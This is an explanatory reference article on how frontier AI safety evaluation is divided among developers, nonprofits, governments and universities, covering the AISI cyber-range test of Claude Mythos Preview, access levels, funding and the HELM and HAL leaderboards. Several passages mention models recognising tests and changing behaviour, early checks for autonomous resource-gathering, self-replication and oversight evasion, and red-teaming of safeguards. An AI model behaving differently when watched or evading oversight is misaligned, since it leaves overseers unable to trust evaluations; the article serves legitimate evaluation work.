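# Who evaluates frontier AI systems: how safety evaluation work is spread across universities, companies, nonprofits and governments

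## What evaluating a frontier model takes, and which kinds of institution do it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers run many of these tests and report them in a system card, a document they publish with the model. Organisations outside the developer, known as third-party evaluators, run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections it needs.

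The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, sorts the tests into three groups by purpose in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Maximal capability evaluations measure the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. Safeguard evaluations measure what a user can still get out of the model once the safeguards are in place. Uplift studies compare how well two groups of people do on steps of a risky task, one with the model and one with only other resources, such as web search. The gap between the groups indicates how much risk the model adds.

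### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI built the tasks, ran them and published the results itself.

Evaluation begins with choosing a risk. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes mapping the routes by which a model's ability could lead to real harm, which it calls risk modelling. This requires experts in the relevant field and often sensitive information about who might attack and how. Here the risk was that a model could break into an organisation's network and move through it on its own.

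Evaluators next need tasks to give the model. AISI had long relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data in a target computer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

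Building tasks like this takes security specialists, software engineers and a lot of time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, estimated in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that one high-quality set of tests can take a small team several months of full-time work, and that running tests is often only about a tenth of the total cost. Errors are easy to make. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), drew 2,294 programming problems from real projects, and a significant number turned out to be underspecified or unsolvable. Producing a corrected version meant hiring skilled engineers to check each problem by hand. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that, to be realistic, hacking tests now need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which makes the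 tests far more complex and expensive to build.

The evaluator also needs access to the model. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but testing an unreleased one requires the developer's cooperation. AISI asks for both the version intended for release and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to write an attack, evaluators learn little about whether it could. AISI also wants to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and talk to the company staff who know it best.

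The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators try different prompts and settings, train the model further on similar tasks, or surround it with software that lets it use tools and retry after errors. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up for The Last Ones, in which the model worked inside a standard agent program with professional hacking tools, and the software condensed earlier material so that long attempts could continue. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if the evaluator practises on the tasks that count, so AISI keeps the two sets separate. It is harder to know when to stop, because, as Apollo Research pointed out, the field has no principled measure of how hard an evaluator has tried. A failure may therefore be due to weak elicitation as much as to the model's limits.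 A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Running the test takes computing power. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It scored attempts by the number of steps completed, which measures progress even before any model can finish the attack. (For tests with written answers, experts write a marking scheme and a second model usually applies it, after checks against human markers.) Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so the result depends partly on how much computing power the evaluator has available.

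Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 7% to about 65%. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at some point in its training), which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That difference alone could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the earlier one had never finished, a simulated attack on industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts. This makes a real improvement more likely, and it means that a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

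Evaluators can compare a model's score with the performance of humans (experts or novices, depending on the risk), with the scores of earlier models, or with a threshold fixed in advance at which the developer must act. Human comparisons raise design problems, such as whether participants may use the internet, how long they get and whether they have any reason to try hard. For The Last Ones, AISI used earlier models and its estimate that the task would take 20 hours of human work.

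The last step is the report. AISI drafts its methods and the expected form of its results before it receives a model, so that review does not reduce the time for testing. In its account of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

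AISI published those findings itself, but evaluators working under contract may need permission to publish. Under the agreements excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and evaluators need the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

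How long an evaluation takes depends on its depth. AISI allows one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests, including checking and reporting. An uplift study, or an assessment in which human experts probe the model, may take several weeks.

### Levels of access

What an evaluator can learn depends heavily on what the developer provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of access to the model itself in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

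| Access | What the evaluator can do | Consequence for the results |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the same product as the public | Safeguards can hide abilities, and usage caps limit the number of trials |
| Black-box | Query the unreleased model and read its outputs; this can extend to earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities can come to light before release, but much depends on the evaluator's prompts |
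| Grey-box | Train the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity | Estimates are more precise, and hidden behaviour is easier to bring out |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states; train it towards any chosen objective | The most accurate assessment, with the greatest risk of leaking the developer's secrets |

The amount of information an evaluator gets about the model also varies. At the low end, a company may only confirm or deny something about the tests it ran itself. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the high end, an evaluator reads the company's full internal reports and transcripts, which can show whether a poor score came from a weak model or a weak test.

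Time matters as much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed.

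Developers have reasons to limit deep access, which could expose trade secrets or ways around safeguards and which staff have to supervise. Charnock and colleagues think that restricted interfaces and confidentiality agreements can address most of these concerns, and that grey-box access is already feasible. In public information, they found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. Outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), and some evaluators have since begun working inside the companies.

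### From benchmarks to whole companies

"Evaluating frontier models" can mean several different jobs. The most open one, which needs no permission from developers, is publishing a benchmark that anyone with access to a model can run. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is an open collection of simulated networks for measuring how well AI systems attack them.

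Testing a released model also requires someone to pay for the computing and elicit the model's capabilities, and by then the public already has the model. Testing before release can still change what the developer does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite problems that the British and American government institutes found and developers fixed before release. They also report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

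The broadest task is to review a company's safety case, its full argument that a model and the arrangements around it are safe enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, the use of models inside the company and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching the public. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from the company's models among the first such audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Documents alone may not be enough for such a review. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

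Outside experts can also review a developer's test when they could not run it themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for that, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its methods and results, and changed the training process in response to their comments.

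### Who does the work

Five kinds of institution evaluate frontier models. Universities have subject experts and researchers who can build new tests, but they mostly work with the public versions of models. Developers have the model, the computing power and the internal records, but they also have a conflict of interest because they judge whether a model is too risky to release and profit from releasing it. Nonprofits such as METR, and specialist firms such as EquiStamp that build and run tests as a business, are outside the developers but rely on them to voluntarily grant anything beyond public access. Government bodies can use secret intelligence about threats, though Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough technical staff.

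Within each of these kinds of institution, some groups publish a single benchmark, while others test each new model as it appears. This reference uses "standing evaluation group", which is not an established term, to mean a group that has dedicated staff and evaluates successive frontier models as its main work. The term can include a team inside a developer, but not a university laboratory that releases a benchmark, even a good one, and then moves on to another subject.

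*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated attacks. This let the researchers trace a trend across generations, which a single test of a single model cannot show.

### How the field began

The Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, set up ARC Evals in 2022. The project tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. Beth Barnes, who led it, wrote that the team was checking whether the models could gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. According to Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the danger threshold at the time was whether a model could plausibly copy itself without help, assuming that no human resisted. The project later separated from the Alignment Research Center and became METR.

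Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, the first national institute for evaluating frontier AI. In its first year, it tested several models before their release and published Inspect, a free software framework for writing and running evaluations. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

By late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework that tied the company's decisions to test results. If tests detected certain abilities in a model, the framework called for stronger protections or a delayed release. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

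These commitments created demand for tests, and in November 2024 Apollo Research argued that supply could fall behind, a shortfall it called the "evals gap". More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and each test becomes harder to build once models carry out long tasks instead of answering questions. The stakes also rise, because a result that delays a release can cost a company a great deal of money and give it a motive to dispute the test. Some of the frameworks already relied on evaluations that did not exist. Apollo called for funding to build tests as well as run them, research into testing methods, and stronger market incentives, since most of the work depended on voluntary promises.

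Apollo does this work, so it had an interest in the conclusion, and it based its claim that existing tests covered too little on conversations with people in the field, not on a survey. Its account of the costs has proved more accurate than its hope that foresight would close the gap. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had, often through a capped connection shared with other testers.

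## How 519 evaluations in 75 system cards divide among evaluators

Of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, 68% were internal, meaning that the company that built the model ran them. The figure comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which matched each evaluation to its evaluator and then matched the evaluators to their funders.

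About 353 of the 519 evaluations were internal and about 166 were not. The average card cited 6.9 evaluations, 4.7 of them internal and 2.2 not. Outside evaluations may be spread unevenly, since one card with nine and three cards with none would give almost the same average. There may also be fewer than 166 outside evaluators, because one organisation can run several evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes the visible layer of outside evaluation as thin, with the same organisations recurring across developers. Some of these organisations receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

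Anyone counting evaluations by evaluator has to decide what "internal" means when several parties share a test. University researchers wrote SWE-bench, for example, but a developer that runs it on its own model chooses the settings and decides whether to publish the score. This evaluation is external if classified by who wrote the test but internal if classified by who ran it. Classifying by who ran it is more useful for judging independence, because whoever runs the test controls elicitation and reporting.

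### Evaluations that never reach a system card

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. They found that some system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, often reports that third parties assessed a model but doesn't name them, so nobody can trace their funding. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since details of a weapons-related test could help an attacker, but Brundage and colleagues think this explains only part of the missing information.

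Several developers also privately share many details of their evaluations with selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A government institute may therefore know much more about a test than a reader of the system card does.

Other outside work is not tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Because it assessed companies rather than single models and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, a search through system cards could miss this work. METR also sometimes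 tests models after their release without involving the developer, as it explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and those results come too late for the original system card.

These omissions would have to be large to overturn the main result. Outside evaluations would equal internal ones only if the 75 cards had left out about 187 outside evaluations, or 2.5 per card, and no internal ones. Developers probably leave out some of their own tests too, which would push the internal share up. The count is therefore fairly strong evidence that developers do most of the evaluations they cite at release. It is weaker evidence that little outside evaluation happens at all, because much outside work appears elsewhere.

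A count of benchmark scores gives almost the opposite result. *A reporting layer*, by EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation, collected 134,652 reported scores, and 92% of them came from third parties. The results differ largely because the two studies count different units. A leaderboard that runs one benchmark on 100 models produces 100 scores, while a system card covers one model or a small family of them. Large test suites also raise the total. aiXamine accounts for 311 of the benchmarks in the collection, compared with 7 for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Anyone with ordinary access to a released model can produce most of these scores. The collection therefore measures who publishes benchmark scores, while the system-card study measures whose evidence developers cite when they release a model.

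EvalEval found that scores from different parties diverged in 21% of the cases it could compare. It also found that 78% of the scores lack at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on the length of the model's output. An outside score may therefore differ from the developer's because of the settings, and readers often lack the information to tell whether it does.

### What one item in the count can contain

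Counting evaluations gives them all equal weight, although some take far more effort than others. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports large differences in cost even among automated benchmarks. Running nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 per pairing. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. These figures exclude the cost of building the benchmarks.

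Outside testers vary just as much. One developer's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, ran automated tests and had people probe the model by hand. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, replicate itself or carry out sabotage. Testers on Gray Swan Arena, a platform for attacking AI systems, looked for ways around the safeguards. The list also includes the red team at Microsoft, which also develops AI. None of the nine had continuous access for more than three weeks.

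The 68% figure is the developers' share of the evaluations, not of the effort or of what anyone learned about the models. There are about 2.1 internal evaluations for every outside one, so outsiders would have done over half of the work if their average evaluation took more than 2.1 times as much work as the average internal one. It is just as possible that the average internal evaluation took more work, since some are very large.

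An entry also gives little indication of who controlled the test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that frontier companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. They also point out that results for a model do not carry over automatically to the products built on it. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and the second use may need an outside evaluation even if the first does not. Tests in a system card cannot settle that question. (Most of the authors work at organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a wider role for it.)

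Control can be just as uneven when no company is in charge. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. It distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources the test needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In all three tests, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute annotated data in the earlier work, then built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 test led by Singapore and Britain. Its staff co-authored the report, but there is no published record of it running a model.

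Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources behind it never achieved more than partial independence. They used public documents, so they may have missed work that nobody wrote up, and they accept that Kenya might have been able to run the tests itself. Still, crediting every participant equally in a count would hide the difference between contributing tasks to an evaluation and being able to repeat it.

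### Who pays for outside evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces funding for the outside evaluations to a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It finds that the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

The comparison with chance matters because random allocation already produces some concentration. Suppose ten funders make 20 grants, and each grant is equally likely to come from any of them. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. If every funder made exactly two grants, the measure would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Random allocation gives 0.145 on average, because some funders happen to make four grants and others none. If one funder made ten grants and the other nine shared the rest as evenly as possible, the measure would be 0.28. Researchers can simulate the random allocation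 thousands of times, and if it almost never reaches the concentration they observed, chance is a poor explanation.

But comparison with chance is a weak test, because some funders have far more money than others and many choose evaluators out of a particular interest in AI risk. The result supports the claim that a few sources recur, but it does not establish that those sources influence what evaluators find. A more direct worry is that several evaluators could lose income at once if a major funder withdrew.

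The kind of funding matters as well as its concentration. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but they treat credits for using a company's model as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them. Brundage and colleagues report that most assessment organisations rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies. They warn that evaluators who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may drift towards approving whatever the client does. Their example is the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen ended up auditing work it had helped to design.

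Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, but it uses free access and tokens from them. An evaluator that wants to test the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that builds it. Brundage and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. They discuss other ways to pay for evaluations, including industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

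### The size and location of the field

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Britain's AISI reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially fewer resources.

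The main private evaluators named are METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, a security company. The main public ones are AISI and CAISI. All six are among the nine testers listed in the Future of Life Institute's entry for one developer (Irregular under its former name, Pattern Labs), which fits the finding that the same evaluators recur.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their staffing estimate is rough. It leaves out the developers' own teams, academics, and the conventional security auditors who check a company's defences against ordinary hacking. Several of the authors work for evaluators, so they know the field well but also stand to gain if it grows. However, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, broadly agrees with them. It wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous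 and secure assessments. This agreement between evaluators and the industry they test makes it credible that the field is small, even if the headcounts have changed since January 2026.

Evaluators are also concentrated geographically. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates evaluators, are all in the United States and Britain. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese frontier system before its release. They suggest that the forum's membership may reflect a shortage of evaluators elsewhere more than a lack of political support, since a framework from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, mentions third-party audits. Laws create further obstacles, since China requires companies to store certain data locally and restricts its transfer abroad, and American rules can block transactions that would give rival countries access to AI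 technology. But Brundage and colleagues are mostly at American and European institutions and could easily have missed confidential testing inside China, so their evidence is stronger on where public evaluators are located than on what happens in Chinese companies.

### The gap between evaluation and auditing

A system card may cite several outside tests even though nobody outside the company has checked the card's overall safety claims. Brundage and colleagues compare outside assessment as of January 2026 with the auditing they would like to see.

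| Dimension | Outside assessment in January 2026 | The auditing they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; details depend on the agreement with the company | Standard public reports, with reasons for anything removed |
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's, with a few deeper pilots | Similar to a trusted engineer's, in a secure setting |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
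| Standardisation | Early proposals and individually negotiated contracts | Clear professional norms with incentives to follow them |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots that stay valid for an unknown time | Continuous checks that downgrade a conclusion when the system changes |
| Scope | Mainly the capabilities of models | The whole company, including its security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | Every frontier developer |
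| Independence | Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill | Access and income are secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialised private evaluators and government agencies | An established mixture of private and public auditors |

The proposals in the right-hand column are deliberately ambitious, so the size of the gap between them and current practice depends partly on the standard the authors chose. The descriptions of current practice are based on published work where it exists and otherwise on the authors' experience.

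Some of the shortcomings have mundane causes. Outside evaluators told to use an ordinary connection may face very low usage limits, or faults that appear only hours into a benchmark run. A company may update the model halfway through a test, or switch to a weaker version when its servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. Any of these problems can spoil a comparison between models, and evaluators with only brief access have little time to rerun the test.

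Practice changed in some of these areas during 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's written reasoning. In an exercise that February and March, every participating company gave METR the written reasoning of internal models, and METR also examined how the companies used AI internally. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. These were still exceptions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, found that most outside evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough.

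Laws have slowly begun to address scale. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California created an official designation for independent evaluators in September 2026 but does not require developers to use one. A bill in the US Congress would go further and require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. As of November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues found that independent evaluation still relied on the goodwill of a few companies, consistent with the January assessment.

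Mandatory audits would also require enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide basic audits for all frontier developers if it drew on a wider pool of talent, but could not immediately meet demand for the most thorough kind. They propose, among other things, training professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students as auditors, since many already have the technical skills.

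## Evaluation research at universities

Many academics build safety tests, but most of the institutions involved have published only one. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Researchers from only universities and nonprofits produced 69 of them, and mixed teams of academics and company researchers produced another 45. Contributors to the 144 datasets had 156 different affiliations, 101 of which each appear on only one dataset. The five most frequent are Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, with 15 datasets each, UC Berkeley with 14, and the University of Washington and Meta with 13 each.

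Even Stanford's 15 datasets do not show that it has a standing evaluation group. Röttger and colleagues credited each dataset to every affiliation of every co-author, so the 15 could come from unrelated projects. A dataset also provides only the material for a test, and publishing one does not commit anyone to run it on the next model. The total number of datasets has probably grown a lot since the review, because 43 appeared in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and Röttger and colleagues expected a new record in 2025. Their count excluded tests that use images or audio, tests of models that generate code, and anything the public could not download.

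Developers used few of these 144 datasets. Röttger and colleagues read the publications for 29 leading model releases, taken from a popular ranking in July 2024. Sixteen reported numerical safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on data that the developer had not disclosed. Only 14 open safety datasets appeared in the 29 publications, six of them just once. The five most popular dated from 2020 or 2022, although over two thirds of the 144 came out in 2023 or later. Some of the older datasets consist of sentences for a model to complete, which is not how people use a chatbot.

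Academic interest looks just as wide in a count of papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by six American universities and five companies. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for terms such as "language model" in titles and abstracts, and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used one of OpenAI's models to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The universities wrote 795 of these, about 12% of their papers in the collection, and the companies wrote 383, about 15% of theirs.

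Other researchers cite the companies' work far more than the universities'. Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities but received 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

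The counts of 795 and 383 include work ranging from training methods to policy research, so they don't measure how many evaluations were done. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, where developers report most of their own tests. The study is therefore weak evidence about who tests frontier models, though it is good evidence that academics at leading universities write a lot about AI safety.

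### HELM

Two university projects have come close to ongoing evaluation. The older is Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). This free software runs many models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions, and public leaderboards show the results. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, it can measure efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, and readers can inspect individual prompts and responses.

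HELM began as an academic project, and its original paper has 50 authors. The first version, in 2022, tested 30 models on 42 sets of tasks and cost roughly $100,000 in total, according to Hugging Face. Fees for testing each commercial model ranged from $85 to $10,926. Open models, which anyone can download and run, each needed between 540 and 4,200 hours of processor time.

Over the next three years, the Stanford team added leaderboards for medicine, finance, safety and other subjects, sometimes with outside partners. 4o4 AI's *HELM Long Context* reports that Stanford worked with the luxury-goods company LVMH on a leaderboard for very long documents, with funding from a programme for Stanford's corporate affiliates. Developers had published their own scores for such documents, but they used different versions of the same benchmarks, so nobody could compare the results. A neutral party can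 solve this problem by testing every model in the same way.

A leaderboard needs new models to stay useful. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), one of the last additions, models built specifically for Arabic did worse than general multilingual ones. But the newest specialised family was over a year old, so the result could reflect the models' age more than the value of specialising.

The Stanford team stopped adding evaluations six months later. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on 1 June 2026, volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available and fix significant bugs when they have time. Outsiders can still contribute code for notable new models, but the leaderboards will receive no new results. The maintainers warn that existing tests may break as companies change their systems or retire old models. On 3 June, Stanford published a correction for a bug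 that had affected the Arabic leaderboard.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton researchers began the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to evaluate agents, much as HELM evaluates models that answer questions. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The researchers left cybersecurity for later. HAL therefore measures general ability more than danger, although its records of agents' actions have revealed some risky behaviour.

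Unlike most leaderboards, HAL reports cost as well as accuracy. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 68%, but the Opus run cost $1,351 and the Sonnet run $506. HAL's first full round of evaluations cost $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model.

Princeton University's *HAL* lists 33 authors, only ten of whom are at Princeton. The others work at universities including Stanford, Berkeley and Ohio State, and at companies including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Four of the 33 also co-wrote the original HELM paper. Funding comes from three Princeton programmes and two philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). OpenAI and Google gave credits for testing their models, so the team depends partly on companies whose products it ranks.

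Both HELM and HAL access commercial models through the companies' APIs, the paid connections that let other software use the models. Neither team reports access to unreleased models. Their results can inform buyers, researchers and regulators, but come too late to affect a model's release.

In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for the next two years, adding new benchmarks and updating the models. By the end of April 2026, the team had paused adding models to the leaderboard to study reliability, meaning whether an agent performs consistently and fails safely. It now publishes reliability scores on a separate dashboard. So by June 2026, neither of the two best-established university leaderboards was adding frontier models as they were released.

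### Why so few groups keep testing

One common explanation is that universities reward new papers more than upkeep, and the publication record fits this. About 78% of the datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* review led to a paper at a conference or in a journal, so a researcher who builds a new test can expect academic credit for it. HELM's documentation lists ten papers that used the software, many of which extended it to a new subject such as images, audio or medicine. Adding a new model to an existing leaderboard produces no paper. After pausing HAL's updates, its team wrote new papers on reliability and on testing agents in real-world settings. This may reflect the same incentive, but the team says it thought those questions mattered more. None of these studies measured how much hiring or promotion committees value maintenance.

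Student turnover is a weaker explanation, at least for HAL. It did not cause the project's pause, since the five people who lead its successor are all on the HAL team. Projects that depend on doctoral students will still lose experienced people regularly, because universities compete for them with companies and specialist evaluators that pay more. Hugging Face cites research showing that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Turnover may matter more at HELM, which now relies on volunteers.

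There is better evidence of a shortage of permanent engineers. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a full week, and running it one task at a time could take several more. Kapoor and colleagues wrote software from scratch to spread the work across hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time to hours. They then had to maintain it. Several of the agent programs broke when OpenAI removed a single setting from two of its models. Some companies switched the model offered under a given name without telling anyone. Other faults lowered scores without causing an error message, so the team had to read the records to find them.

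Upkeep also involves scientific judgment. CORE-Bench, one of HAL's benchmarks, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on it when the team replaced its own agent program with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it reached about 95% after people corrected the automatic grading. The team then declared the benchmark solved. With the old program and grading, the leaderboard would have greatly understated the model's ability. Someone has to make such checks for every benchmark and every new generation of models.

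HELM's maintainers say that they lack the time to support research collaborations and that they expect some tests to fail as companies change their APIs. Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, reported over 100 technical staff. A university could also hire permanent engineers, but it would need funding that lasts longer than a research grant.

Computing cost matters much more for some tests than for others. Later researchers found that HELM could have produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing, because a small share of the questions accounted for most of the differences between models. That would have cut the original $100,000 bill to between $500 and $1,000. Cost alone is therefore a poor explanation for why HELM's updates ended, even if some of its later leaderboards were more expensive to run.

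Agent tests are harder to shrink. Each task requires a long attempt whose outcome varies between runs, and the best method so far cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. That variation also makes a single run unreliable. Running HAL's first round eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or nearly $36,000 per model. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per run, so testing six models three times each would cost about $171,000. OpenAI, which created PaperBench, released a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full one.

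Hugging Face concludes that money now limits academics more than technical ability does. It has some interest in stressing the expense, since it promotes a shared format for evaluation results as a way to save money, but the underlying prices are public. The problem also extends beyond universities. Axios reported in July 2026 that accurate benchmarks of models' security skills were becoming too expensive to build.

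### Terms of service and the safe-harbour letter

Safety testing often requires asking a model for something the company's terms of service forbid. Researchers who try to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, even to report the weakness, can lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish researchers who test models in good faith. A related paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called for legal protection against lawsuits and technical protection against losing access.

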